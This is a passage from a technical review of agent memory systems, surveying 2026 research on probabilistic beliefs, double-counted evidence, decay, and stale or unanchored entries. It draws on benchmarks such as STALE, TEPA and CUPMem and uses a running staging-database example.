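1. It fetches six entries that resemble the task and draws a random value from each entry's distribution.
2. It ranks the entries by a mixture of that value and similarity, and gives up to three of them to the agent, with a short synthesis. The random draw gives little-tried entries an occasional chance, which works against lock-in.
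3. After the task, it repeats the attempt with one entry left out at a time. If the agent succeeds with an entry and fails without it, the entry helped.
4. It trains the estimating model on these comparisons.

Across five benchmarks of reasoning and coding, DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 53.4% with BEAM, 49.5% with the next best memory system and 48.2% without memory. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, the averages were 54.6%, 52.1% and 48.6%. BEAM makes several attempts at each task, which can raise scores by itself, so Xu and colleagues gave three rival systems the same number of attempts on two of the benchmarks and found that BEAM still scored higher.

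The method needs tasks with a known result that the agent can safely repeat, which rules out most deployments. It can also make a false entry look useful. If the agent skips tests on Fridays because of E3, it sees no test failures on Fridays, whatever their cause.

### Remembering and tracking uncertainty

An agent with a probabilistic store might do better because of the probabilities or because it keeps better records. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, tried to separate these effects in ALFWorld and in ScienceWorld, a game about school science experiments. Their Memory version tracked everything the agent had observed. If the agent asked for an object it hadn't yet seen, the software replied only that the object hadn't been observed. The Belief version kept the same record but also listed where the object might be, with probabilities.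 If a spray bottle could be in any of seven places, each had a probability of 0.14. When the agent searched one and found nothing, the software set that place to zero and raised the other six to 0.17.

With Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, Belief consistently did better than Memory. This suggests that a list of what remains possible helps an agent beyond what a record of its observations provides. But some of the gain may come from the game's rules about where each type of object can start, which only the Belief version contained. Kumar and colleagues also wrote the belief updates by hand for each game, so the result doesn't show that a language model could maintain such beliefs itself.

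In another experiment, some starting places were much more likely than others. One agent saw the possible places with their probabilities, and another saw the same places in random order without the probabilities. Both completed about the same number of tasks in the end, but the agent that saw the probabilities needed fewer actions. An agent looking for the cause of the Friday failures could likewise save actions by testing the most likely explanation first.

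### When the Bayesian update makes no difference

Singh (2026) tested whether the updating itself contributes anything in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* Singh's system, Nous, keeps a probability distribution over the possible values of each attribute, for example 0.8 for db-2 and 0.2 for db-5. It updates the distribution using Bayes' rule after each new statement.

On three LoCoMo conversations with 385 questions, Singh replaced Nous's Bayesian update with last-write-wins and left the rest of the system unchanged. A judge model accepted 69.6% of the answers with the Bayesian update and 72.5% without it. F1 was 36.8 with the update and 36.3 without it. A simpler feature, listing all the values an attribute had ever had, mattered more. When Nous stopped doing this, the judge accepted 66.6% of the answers.

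Singh attributes this to Nous treating every statement as equally reliable. With constant reliability, the Bayesian update mostly follows recent or repeated statements. In a simulation without a language model, the update predicted the current value 67.1% of the time, compared with 73.5% for last-write-wins. When each observation's reliability matched that of its source, the Bayesian update reached 100% and last-write-wins reached 74.3%.

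Singh then had a model estimate reliability from the wording of each statement. Phrases such as "I think" lowered it and "confirmed" raised it. The test had 60 scenarios in which an attribute's value might change and some of the statements were false. The table shows the percentage of current values that each method got right:

| Scenario | Last-write-wins | Most frequent value | Model reads all statements | Bayesian, with reliability |
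|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable value, some false statements | 42 | 100 | 75 | 100 |
| Reliable and unreliable statements disagree | 25 | 0 | 83 | 100 |
| Value changes once, without noise | 100 | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Value changed only recently | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| True value hedged, false value asserted | 42 | 50 | 17 | 0 |

Averaged over the first four rows, the Bayesian method scored 100%, last-write-wins 67% and the model that read everything 90%. The gains came from the two rows with noise or conflict. When the value simply changed, last-write-wins did as well.

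The last row shows how much the results depend on the link between confident wording and truth, which Singh built into the other four kinds of scenario. Real speakers may be confidently wrong more often than in those scenarios. An attacker can also write confidently, so Singh separately caps a statement's reliability according to its source.

The update formula also has the weakness that it can count a hedged statement as evidence against what it says. It gives the stated value a likelihood of $r$, the reliability, and spreads $1-r$ over the alternatives. Hedged statements in the test had an average reliability of 0.23. If db-2 and db-5 are the only options, a remark such as "I think staging is on db-5" with a reliability of 0.25 has a likelihood ratio of 1 to 3 for db-5 over db-2, which would raise the probability of db-2 from 0.80 to 0.92. A tentative report should be weak evidence for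 what it says. The flaw does little harm in scenarios where hedged statements are usually false.

### What LoCoMo can measure

Most LoCoMo questions concern facts that someone states once, or that change without going back and forth. The benchmark can compare how well systems extract and find information, but it gives them little chance to benefit from weighing conflicting evidence. BeliefMem's LoCoMo score is therefore weak support for storing probabilities. A better test would mix true and false reports of varying reliability, preferably from real conversations, and include cases where the newest statement is wrong.

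LoCoMo scores also depend heavily on how researchers grade the answers. When Nous was tested on the full benchmark, its answers averaged 60.0 with a lenient judge model and 32.5 with strict F1. Singh cites a Penfield Labs audit which found that about 6.4% of the reference answers contained errors and that a judge accepted up to 63% of deliberately wrong answers.

Published baseline scores are easy to mix up. Singh reports that Nous scored 51.1 on questions about time and that A-MEM, another memory system, scored 12.1. Liao and colleagues list the same four A-MEM scores but assign 12.1 to open-domain questions and 45.9 to questions about time. If Liao and colleagues' labels are right, Nous's lead on questions about time shrinks from 39 points to about 5.

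### Confidence that a model states about itself

BeliefMem relies on a language model to estimate the strength of evidence. Such estimates are calibrated if claims given a probability of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time (*When Confidence Fails*, 2026). Models are often miscalibrated. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence to parts of the network that respond to the answer a model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct.

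Larger models can have the same problem. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models had to guess an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the guess was right or tended to be higher when the guess was wrong. That is only one unusual task. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence exceeded their success rate but was still useful for ranking.

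If entries with higher scores are right more often, a developer can correct the scores. If checks show that entries scored 0.9 are right 60% of the time, the store can treat 0.9 as 0.6. This doesn't help when the scores carry no information about accuracy. Noisy-OR also makes overstatement worse, because three observations that a model wrongly rates at 0.8 raise an entry to BeliefMem's maximum of 0.99.

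An accurate score also has to influence what the agent does. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that models often adopted a wrong answer from an outside source after correctly rejecting it in a separate check. On problems with logical constraints, they did so 93% to 100% of the time. Kumar and colleagues' agents did use the probabilities they saw. A low score beside E3 may therefore restrain an agent, but a developer would have to test this.

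### Counting the same evidence twice

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) cites Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. The same mistake is easy to make with a memory store. In *Zengram-Lite* (2026), a memory system that runs in a web browser, an operation called "confirm" raises a fact's confidence when the agent sees or validates it again. If an agent rereads its own note of E3 and calls "confirm", the confidence in its guess rises without any new evidence.

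No formula can prevent this using the reports alone. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves it with two matching reports about a claim that starts at even odds. If each report is right two times in three and the second is a copy of the first, the probability should be 0.67. If the reports are independent, it should be 0.80. The software receives the same two reports in both cases, so any single answer is wrong in at least one of them.

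The store therefore has to record where each report came from. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) counts each original observation once, no matter how many later reports derive from it. In *AlphaBet* (2026), a forecasting agent keeps a ledger of evidence with notes on each item. A note might say, for example, that three articles cite the same press release. The agent has to write this down because its reasoning doesn't carry over to later steps.

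Counting each source once can also discard real evidence. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gave models three reports from each of two sources. Every report had a 65% chance of being right, and the prompt stated how strongly reports from the same source were correlated. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth 3 independent reports at a correlation of 0, 1.70 at 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6, and 1 when they were effectively copies.

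Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities without help. Telling them to count each source once made their answers less accurate whenever the reports contained some independent information. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three copies the weight of 2.9 independent reports, so the instruction improved its answers for copies, but it made them worse when the reports were independent. The best current models can evidently do this arithmetic if they know how the reports are related. If E3's three confirmations were worth 1.7 independent ones, the odds would be about 3.2 to 1, a probability of 0.76, which is between the two answers worked out earlier for E3.

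### Old entries and false entries

Many stores also lower an entry's standing as it ages. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical formula, in which an entry's score is

$$\alpha\cdot\text{similarity}+(1-\alpha)\,e^{-\lambda\,\Delta t},$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time since the agent last used the entry. The guide argues that this favours current information when old and new entries conflict. But being old doesn't make an entry false, and being used doesn't make it true. If no deployment comes up for a month, E2, the rule that Dana must approve deployments, fades although it still applies. E1 stays fresh if the agent uses it every day, even after staging has moved to another database.

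In a medical example from *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026), all facts decay at the same rate. A 160-day-old genetic test result scores 0.084, while blood pressure readings from about 100 days ago score 0.218, even though the mutation is permanent and the readings are out of date. The paper proposes learning a separate shelf life for each type of fact.

Nous instead moves an attribute's probabilities gradually towards equal values as they age, so db-2 might fall from 0.9 to 0.7 while db-5 rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The agent becomes less sure without treating the old value as false. Singh didn't test this feature, because the LoCoMo evaluation never triggered it.

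The experiments give little evidence that decay makes agents more accurate. *Caching for the Future* (2026) reports that removing decay by entry type changed accuracy on facts and on recognizing outdated ones by at most 1.3 percentage points, although a measure of generalization fell sharply. In BeliefMem's ALFWorld tests, the best average, 60.6%, came with $\lambda=1$, which means no decay. A version labelled "without decay" should have been identical but scored 59.8%, about the same as the 59.9% with strong decay, so the differences between settings may be just noise.

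## Stale entries: true when written, false when used

An entry is stale if it was true when the agent wrote it but no longer is. An entry that was wrong from the start isn't stale and needs a correction instead. E1, "Staging uses database db-2", was true from March until somebody edited the configuration file on 1 June, which made it stale. Lowering an entry's score with age amounts to guessing when the world will change, and no decay rate could have predicted that date.

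A stale entry can still be useful as history. The grading instructions in *PACMI* count an answer as a stale-memory error only if it presents outdated information as current. An agent can correctly use E1 in June to find out where April's test data went, but it would be making an error if it sent new test data to db-2.

### How an entry goes out of date

An agent can learn of a change in three ways:

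- **The new value is stated outright.** A user writes, "Staging has moved from db-2 to db-5."
- **The new value is implied.** A user writes, "I've reset the password on db-5 so the testers can get into staging." The message mentions neither db-2 nor a move, but it implies that E1 is out of date.
- **A change elsewhere undermines the entry.** When E1 changes, E4, "The nightly export reads from db-2", loses its support, although no message mentions the export.

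Stores that compare new facts with old ones are built mainly for changes that somebody states outright. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, call the other two cases implicit conflicts. Suppose an old message $m_o$ supports a belief $v_o(a)$ about some attribute $a$, such as where the user lives. A later message $m_n$ creates an implicit conflict if, together with general world knowledge $\mathcal{K}$, it makes that belief false,

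$$m_n \models_{\mathcal{K}} \neg v_o(a),$$

and if no message after $m_o$ openly negates or corrects the belief. A phrase such as "I no longer" would make the conflict explicit.

In a same-attribute conflict, both messages concern $a$. For example, a user gives Seattle as their home and, some sessions later, talks about getting the utilities connected in their new Portland apartment. In a propagated conflict, the new message concerns something else that affects $a$. A user says they cycle to work every day and later reports a broken leg, which rules out cycling for now, even though the new message doesn't mention the commute.

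E4 fits this definition only in part, because the new configuration removes the agent's reason for believing E4 without showing that it is false. Some of the benchmark's own conflicts also depend on inferences that are only probable. In one, a user who had got used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, after relentless dry heat drove it indoors. The benchmark treats the belief that the user lives in Portland as invalid, but someone on a long visit to the desert could have written the same message.

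### The STALE benchmark

STALE contains 400 scenarios, half of each type. For each one, a language model wrote an old statement about a personal attribute, such as a commute or a diet, and then a later statement that implicitly undermined it. A judge model rejected pairs that were implausible, did not conflict or conflicted too obviously, and the researchers reviewed every scenario by hand. They expanded both statements into short chats and placed these chats in a history of 50 sessions, about 150,000 tokens long. They filtered the other sessions so that nothing else in the history was relevant to the change.

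Each scenario comes with three questions. In one example, a user loves a ten-mile bike ride to the office and later complains about having to wear a leg cast for six more weeks. The questions are:

- **Direct:** Does the user still commute by bike?
- **Loaded:** Since the user enjoys the daily bike commute, can you recommend a new scenic route for tomorrow?
- **Unprompted:** I have a meeting at the office tomorrow morning. What is the best way for me to get there?

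Chao and colleagues call the three abilities state resolution, premise resistance and implicit policy adaptation. The table shows the percentage of questions each selected system got right. The first four rows are models with the history in their context, and the last four are memory systems that used GPT-4o-mini.

| System | Overall | Direct: same attribute | Direct: propagated | Loaded: same attribute | Loaded: propagated | Unprompted: same attribute | Unprompted: propagated |
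|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.2 | 92 | 69 | 30 | 14 | 71 | 55 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 31.3 | 76 | 42 | 4 | 3.5 | 39 | 23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.7 | 35 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 29 | 17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.7 | 30 | 9.5 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 1.5 |
| LightMem | 17.8 | 52.5 | 21.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 23.5 | 7.5 |
| Mem0 | 8.3 | 17 | 3.5 | 1 | 0 | 22 | 6.5 |
| Zep | 6 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 19 | 3 |
| CUPMem | 68 | 91 | 89 | 78 | 75 | 32 | 43 |

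The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall. In same-attribute cases, it recognized the change 92% of the time when asked directly, but only 30% of the time when the question presupposed the old fact. People's requests often contain such assumptions. A user who says "load the test data into db-2 as usual" assumes that staging still uses db-2, and an agent that names the right database when asked directly might still comply.

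Propagated conflicts were harder for nearly every system. Adding a memory system also didn't reliably help. Of the five existing systems tested, only LightMem did better than GPT-4o-mini alone. The comparison slightly favours the plain model, because the researchers cut unrelated sessions to fit the history into its context window.

A language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 95.8% of a sample of 240. On unprompted questions, it rejected 7 of the 42 answers that the human graders accepted, and accepted none that they rejected, so the scores in those columns are probably a little low.

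A more important limitation of STALE is that every scenario contains a change, so the right answer to the direct question is always that the old belief may no longer hold. An agent that distrusted all its memories would do well on the direct and loaded questions. The benchmark therefore can't measure how often a system discards entries that are still true.

### Retrieved but not used

Chao and colleagues traced LightMem's failures to find out whether it was missing the new evidence or ignoring it. They checked the 20 entries that LightMem retrieved for each question:

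| Question | New evidence retrieved | Old evidence ranked first | Wrong answers when new evidence was retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 77.5% | 88.2% | 56.1% |
| Loaded | 77.5% | 84.5% | 99.0% |
| Unprompted | 67.8% | 25.5% | 78.6% |

Most failures therefore happened even though the agent had the update in its context. With loaded questions, having the new evidence made almost no difference.

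LightMem could have retired the old entry earlier, when it saved the new one. At that point it retrieves the three most similar entries, which included the old one in 60.5% of cases. It classified only 3.3% of these old entries as needing an update, so it acted on about 2% of the conflicts and otherwise left both entries in the store.

In one of the traces, a user had moved from Seattle to Austin. When asked directly, the agent answered that the user had moved. When asked for neighbourhood resources in Seattle, it retrieved the old Seattle entry first and the best Austin entry tenth, and gave advice about Seattle. But ranking the newer entry low doesn't always cause a failure. In another trace, a user who used to see friends twice a week had started night shifts that left one free evening. The agent correctly warned against committing to two evenings a week, although the old entry ranked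 first and the new evidence fourth.

The researchers also measured attention, the weights by which a model draws on different parts of its input, in two Qwen3.5 models without a memory system. Tokens in the question put clear weight on both the old and the new session, but tokens in the new session put little weight on the old one. This suggests that the models mostly selected between the two sessions once they reached the question, rather than reconciling them while reading the history. When the models answered unprompted questions correctly, they tended to put relatively more weight on the new session. This is only a correlation, and attention doesn't fully determine what a model outputs.

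### CUPMem

In response, Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMem, that decides what to do about old entries when new evidence arrives, before anyone asks a question. It sorts entries into slots in ten areas of a user's life, such as health, living arrangements and transport. Some slots hold one current value, and others can hold several.

After each session, a model extracts statements about the user's current state and updates the slots they concern. The system then collects old entries that the change might have undermined:

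$$\mathcal{R} = \mathcal{R}^{\text{direct}} \cup \mathcal{R}^{\text{affected}} \cup \mathcal{R}^{\text{global}}.$$

The direct set comes from the areas that the new evidence mentions. For the affected set, a model uses common sense to predict which other areas the change could affect. For example, a broken leg, which is filed under health, can also bring in entries about commuting. The global set adds a few more candidates from anywhere in the store, in case the prediction missed something.

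A model then gives each candidate one of four verdicts. Applied to the staging store, they might work like this:

| Verdict | What happens to the old entry | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | It stays active | E2, the approval rule, after staging moves |
| Stale | It goes into the archive as history | E3, the guess about the backup job, after the team abolishes that job |
| Replace | A new value takes its place | E1, when the agent reads db-5 in the file |
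| Unknown | The agent may no longer rely on it, but no new value is known | E4, until somebody checks the export |

The verdict "unknown" suits entries like E4, which lose their support without being shown false. Doyle's truth maintenance system similarly marks a belief "out" when it loses its support.

When a question arrives, CUPMem identifies the question's presuppositions and labels each as supported, outdated or unresolved. It blocks the outdated ones and gives the answering model only the current state, with stale entries marked as history.

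With GPT-4o-mini, CUPMem raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The largest gains came on loaded questions, where scores rose from 0% to 78% for same-attribute conflicts and 75% for propagated ones. On unprompted questions, it reached only 32% and 43% respectively, below the 71% and 55% that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached without any memory system. A likely reason is that a loaded question contains the old belief, which the system can check, while an unprompted question, such as a request for a commute plan, doesn't.

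CUPMem cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem. It also depends on a fixed list of slots, none of which fits a staging database. The same team designed the benchmark and the system, although they fixed the slots before the evaluation and didn't take them from the benchmark's list of attributes.

### Newer models

The researchers' code repository, *STALE and CUP-Mem*, adds a result for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 28.3% overall. In same-attribute cases, it correctly answered 50.5% of direct questions and 10% of loaded ones, the same gap as Gemini 3.1 Pro but with lower scores.

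*TRACE* reuses the propagated conflicts in a different setting, where one agent leaves a team, four others change the shared state, and the first agent returns. Without TRACE, the best methods scored 70.3% with Gemini 3 Flash, 30.0% with Qwen3.5-122B and 26.9% with DeepSeek V4 Flash. When TRACE checked which memories the returning agent could still act on, the scores rose to 88.8%, 52.3% and 54.4%. These figures aren't comparable with the original table, because the agents work from a checkpoint of the shared state.

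The same study reran CUPMem with the Qwen model on 60 of these episodes. It scored 80.6% overall and 75% on unprompted questions, so its earlier weakness on those questions may have come partly from GPT-4o-mini. But it used about 2.0 million tokens per episode, compared with 0.5 million for TRACE and 0.22 million for the methods that used the fewest.

*When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026) presents StateAuditor, a system that tries to fix draft answers. Sun and He ran all 400 original scenarios with Claude Sonnet 5 drafting the answers and GPT-5.5 repairing them. A standard way to check a draft is to list its claims and compare each with the evidence, but an answer can depend on an outdated fact without stating it. For example, a list of weekend ideas may include only places in Seattle without saying that the user lives there. In their tests, checking the draft's claims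 found 44% to 100% of outdated assumptions on direct and loaded questions, but only 6% to 38% on unprompted ones.

StateAuditor therefore also lists what has changed about the user and checks whether the draft fits the current values. Sun and He say a draft depends on an attribute if changing the attribute's value would change the substance of the draft, which is similar to the test for operative beliefs. At run time, a model only estimates this dependence. Before a proposed change can trigger a repair, ordinary code checks that the quoted evidence appears in the store and that the new passage is later than the old one. The agent then rewrites the draft, tells the user about the correction, or asks the user to confirm.

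StateAuditor scored 73.6%, compared with 68.6% for its previous version. A control with the same evidence and number of model calls scored 69.2%, so most of the gain came from the new checks. The checks brought no gain on a harder set of scenarios.

*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) reports a similar gap between recognition and action on a separate benchmark. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, were better at noticing and diagnosing a conflict between memories than at expressing suitable uncertainty or asking a question that would settle the conflict. None of these results shows how the strongest models of late 2026 would do on STALE without a memory system.

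### Short notes and long histories

The models in STALE could read the whole history, or nearly all of it. An agent that works from its own notes can also lose an update while writing them. In *Supersede*, Patel (2026) measured this with 78 LongMemEval questions about facts that had changed. In one condition, the model had the relevant sessions, usually about two, in its context. In the other, it read one session at a time, rewrote a note of at most 300 characters after each, and answered from the note alone.

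| Model | Full history | Note only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 77% |

Patel then tested GPT-4.1 mini on 25 of the questions with about 48 sessions instead of two. Accuracy with the 300-character note fell from 68% to 28%. Raising the limit to about 7,150 characters changed every answer, but accuracy stayed at 28% because four questions went from wrong to right and four from right to wrong.

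Patel concludes that neither a better model nor a larger memory closes the gap. The evidence about memory size is weak because it comes from only 25 questions and one small model. The test also doesn't separate stale entries from missing ones. GPT-5.4 answered that it had no information about Rachel when asked where she had moved, so its note had lost the fact. Repeated rewriting can also remove facts that never changed. A control with unchanged facts would show how much of the loss is specific to updates.

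Reinforcement learning on invented timelines slightly improved the small model Qwen2.5-3B's results on the real conversations, from 7 to 13 correct answers out of 78, though this was a single training run. On similar invented timelines, with changes stated in the form "X is now Y", frontier models that had the history in their context answered every question correctly. This again suggests that openly stated changes are the easy case when the agent can still read them.

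### When a stale entry is worse than none

An agent without E1 would have to look up the database name, while an agent with a stale E1 may send the data to the wrong place. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, measured this kind of harm. In their main test, an agent faces repeated tasks of several types and its store records which tool worked for each. In the reversal phase, the right tool changes without any announcement. Success rates over 50 runs were:

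| Store | Success during the reversal |
|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 0.21 |
| Last-write-wins | 0.21 |
| No memory | 0.31 |
| Clears everything after repeated failures | 0.80 |
| TEPA, which retires entries one at a time | 0.95 |

Last-write-wins failed because it saved only successful attempts. The agent kept choosing the old tool, which no longer worked, so it never had a new success to overwrite the entry. A similar self-reinforcing error occurs when an agent avoids a service after a few timeouts.

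TEPA counts how often later evidence supports an entry ($s$) and how often it conflicts with it ($f$), and estimates the entry's reliability as

$$q = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}.$$

TEPA retires an entry when $q$ falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. Under that rule alone, if E1 had ten successes, it would take 25 failures to retire it. To react faster, TEPA also retires an entry when its recent success rate drops below 0.34, provided there are at least three outcomes. If the recent window covers three attempts, two failures are enough. The retired entry stays in an archive and can return if the old tool starts working again.

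These figures come from a fixed program that always followed its store. A language model might notice the failures and try another tool. TEPA also needs to know exactly which entries are about the same thing. On short FactConsolidation histories, where each change is stated outright, TEPA and last-write-wins both scored 89%, while a store that kept everything scored 58%. TEPA answered 4% of questions that required a chain of facts and none on the longest histories.

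In another test, where user preferences changed, an agent that kept every memory entry succeeded 14% of the time during the reversal. An agent without memory succeeded 84% of the time, and one using a version of TEPA that tests new entries before using them succeeded 87% of the time. Retiring entries removed the harm, but over the whole test this version of TEPA brought no measurable benefit over having no memory.

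The paper also gives a condition under which a store does more harm than good. Let $\xi$ be the probability that a search returns an outdated value, $\eta$ the probability that the agent then follows it, and $b$ the benefit from entries that are still true. A store that keeps everything is worse than no memory when

$$\xi\,\eta > b.$$

Two earlier experiments suggest how large these numbers can be. In StaleBench, Murshed's test using changing Wikidata facts, ordinary embedding search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of questions, and its top five results contained both an outdated and a current version for 97%. Poikarayil and colleagues found that when an outdated statement was placed beside the newest one, Qwen2.5 followed the outdated statement in 55% of cases and Qwen3 in 12%. Multiplying 0.97 by these rates gives a harm of about 0.53 for Qwen2.5 and 0.12 for Qwen3. This is only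 an illustration, since the numbers come from different tests, but it shows how much the harm depends on the model.

Retrieving more text doesn't solve the problem. When Poikarayil and colleagues raised the amount of retrieved text from 64 to 512 tokens, Qwen2.5's accuracy fell from 45% to 32%, even though that text always included the newest statement. On questions where an outdated statement competed with the current one, accuracy fell from 26% to 12%.

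Overwriting old entries solves the problem of staleness, but the system must recognize when two statements concern the same fact. In StaleBench, overwriting removed nearly all outdated results when statements used full names, and it cut the store from 995 entries to fewer than 470. Shortened names made the statements much harder to match. A developer who judged stores only by the first search result could also choose the wrong one. In 13 of 42 comparisons, that measure ranked two stores in the opposite order from their final answers. Checking whether the results mixed old and new versions reversed the order in only two comparisons.

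### When the date is misleading

Showing dates lets a capable model choose the current version, but only if the dates are right. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested four Qwen3 models on tasks such as booking a meeting room. The prompt gave the correct room as the current output of a calendar tool, but also included a stored note that named a different room. The researchers then made the note more convincing, mainly by making it look more recent.

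| Model size (parameters) | Follows a plain outdated note | Follows the most convincing version | Average effect of dating the note newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 19% | 63% | +26 points |
| 1.7 billion | 0% | 72% | +15 points |
| 4 billion | 0% | 93% | +52 points |
| 8 billion | 0% | 100% | +56 points |

The larger models ignored a plain outdated note but were the most easily misled by a newer date. A date one day newer than the calendar's information was enough to cause the effect. A separate test showed that the larger models read the dates correctly, so the error came from relying on them. An official-sounding source had a much smaller effect, 11 to 14 points. Without the calendar information, all four models followed an outdated note almost every time, since they had no other information.

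A store that dates each entry by its last edit can make old information look recent. If the agent tidies its notes on 5 June and rewrites E1 without checking it, E1 will look newer than the db-5 reading of 2 June, even though the evidence for E1 dates from March. Recording the time of observation separately from the time of writing would prevent this.

Adding metadata to the entries improved accuracy for all four models, especially the two larger ones. Settling the conflict before the models read the entries brought all four close to a perfect score. Even the largest of the four is small by current standards, and stronger models may weigh dates against other evidence more sensibly.

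Whether a model should also read a fact's old versions depends partly on their format. In *Ground Truth First* (2026), 79 of 81 answers about changed facts were right when the store described a fact's history in prose, compared with 72 when it showed superseded versions as separate dated records.

### Expiry, rechecking and retirement

Developers can delete entries after a set time, check an entry's source before using it, or retire entries when news of a change arrives. They can also audit the finished draft, as StateAuditor does.

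| Remedy | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Any change, eventually, even one that nobody mentions | Changes until the date arrives | Almost no computation, but it deletes true entries |
| Rechecking the source | Any change that shows in the source | Entries without a source to reopen | A lookup at each use |
| Retiring at write time | Changes the agent hears about, including implied ones | Changes that never come up in a session | Model calls after every session, and some true entries retired |
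| Auditing the draft | Outdated assumptions in the answer itself | Updates that the search doesn't return | About six model calls per answer |

**Expiry.** *Agentic memory for GitHub Copilot is in public preview* (GitHub, 2026) states that the coding assistant's memories expire automatically after 28 days. Under that rule E1, written on 3 March, would expire on 31 March, while it was still true. If the agent saved it again each time it expired, the last copy before the move would date from 26 May and would be stale from 1 June until it expired on 23 June.

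A shorter lifetime reduces the stale period but makes the agent relearn more often. If a value changes at random, on average once every $T$ days, and entries last $L$ days, the average share of an entry's life during which it is stale is

$$1-\frac{1-e^{-L/T}}{L/T}.$$

With $L=28$, this is about 14% for a value that changes every 90 days and 2% for one that changes every two years, so a single lifetime suits few entries.

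According to the documentation for the code editor VS Code, Copilot deletes facts and preferences that have gone unused for 28 days. This limits the size of the store, but it has the same flaw as decay through disuse, because the agent would lose E2, the approval rule, after a month without deployments.

Copilot also checks each memory against the current code before using it. The agent stores each fact with citations to the lines of code that support it (GitHub, 2026, *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot*). GitHub had considered a separate service to remove duplicates, settle conflicts and expire old facts, but expected it to be complex and expensive. Memories would also still have needed a check at read time because, for example, a fact learned from one branch may describe code that is never merged into the main version. If a memory turns out to be outdated, the agent can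 mark it down and save a corrected one.

Rechecking is the best remedy for E1. The agent opens the configuration file before it loads any data and finds db-5, even if nobody mentioned the move. It doesn't need to compare entries or infer anything from conversation, so the difficulties that STALE measures don't arise. But a citation helps only if the cited passage would show the change. If staging's database name also depended on a setting elsewhere, the cited line could stay the same while the entry became false. E2 has no file to reopen, so the agent would have to ask the user or Dana. E4's source is E1, so rechecking E1 shows that the reason for E4 no longer holds, but not which database the export reads.

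CUPMem's large gain is the best evidence for retiring outdated entries at write time, especially for facts about people, which an agent can rarely check against a file. The risk is that the system retires entries that are still true. In *TRACE*'s test with shared team memory, agents using its method kept between 93% and 98% of the valid information and rejected more than 98% of the outdated information. An agent that returned with an empty store relied on no outdated information but lost everything that was still valid. In another test, where messages stated each replacement outright, TRACE had no consistent advantage over simpler methods, so its extra overhead is hard to justify there.

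Retiring an entry also has to be reversible, because an old fact can become true again, as when a broken leg heals or a team moves staging back to db-2. In *EvalMem* (2026), a benchmark that tests memory systems on changing facts, rollback cases were the hardest group, with 47.3% accuracy. STALE doesn't test them, because its questions are all set at times when the new state still applies. If retired entries are archived, the agent can restore the old one with its history, but it still has to notice the second change, which may be as implicit as the first.

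These remedies work best in combination. In the staging store, the agent can recheck E1 whenever it needs the database name. When the file shows db-5, the agent can replace E1 and mark E4 unknown. When a task next depends on the export, the agent can open the export's log instead of relying on the old entry. E2 should have no expiry date and stay in force until Dana or the user changes the rule.

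## Unanchored entries: claims whose evidence is missing

An agent can recheck an entry only if it knows where the evidence is. An anchor is a link from an entry to its evidence, which might be a line in a file, a passage in a transcript or a user's statement. E1, the entry about db-2, has an anchor if the store records that the agent read the name in the configuration file on 3 March. An entry is unanchored if nobody recorded its evidence, or if the evidence has disappeared or never existed.

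An unanchored entry may still be true. E2, "Dana must approve deployments", is based on something the user said. If the software deletes the transcript of that session, E2 loses its anchor, but Dana's role doesn't change. Suppose a new colleague then tells the agent that approvals ended in the spring. The agent can't reread the user's words to check whether they covered every deployment or only one release, and it doesn't know whether the user said them before or after the spring. If the rule was a misunderstanding from the start, the agent also can't tell which other entries it wrote because of E2.

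An anchor makes an entry checkable, but the entry can still be false. In an example from *TRACE*, a booking confirmation is authentic and traceable, but somebody has since cancelled the booking. *Remembering Through Change* (2026) describes a memory system for agents that handle images as well as text. It proves that the system's entries can always be traced to the original observations, provided that each entry cites a valid source and the archive keeps that source. The proof doesn't cover whether the entries are true, so somebody still has to check them.

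Sometimes the evidence for an entry exists, but the entry doesn't cite it. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) audits each entry twice, first against the passages that the writing model cited and then against the whole history up to that point. If the history supports the entry but the citations don't, the entry is valid and its citations were incomplete. The audit doesn't count earlier entries derived from the same history as independent evidence, since that would allow circular support.

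### How entries lose their anchors

E3, "Tests fail on Fridays because of the backup job", never had an anchor. The agent could have marked it as a guess when writing it, because the failures and the reasoning were still in context, but the next session gets only the sentence.

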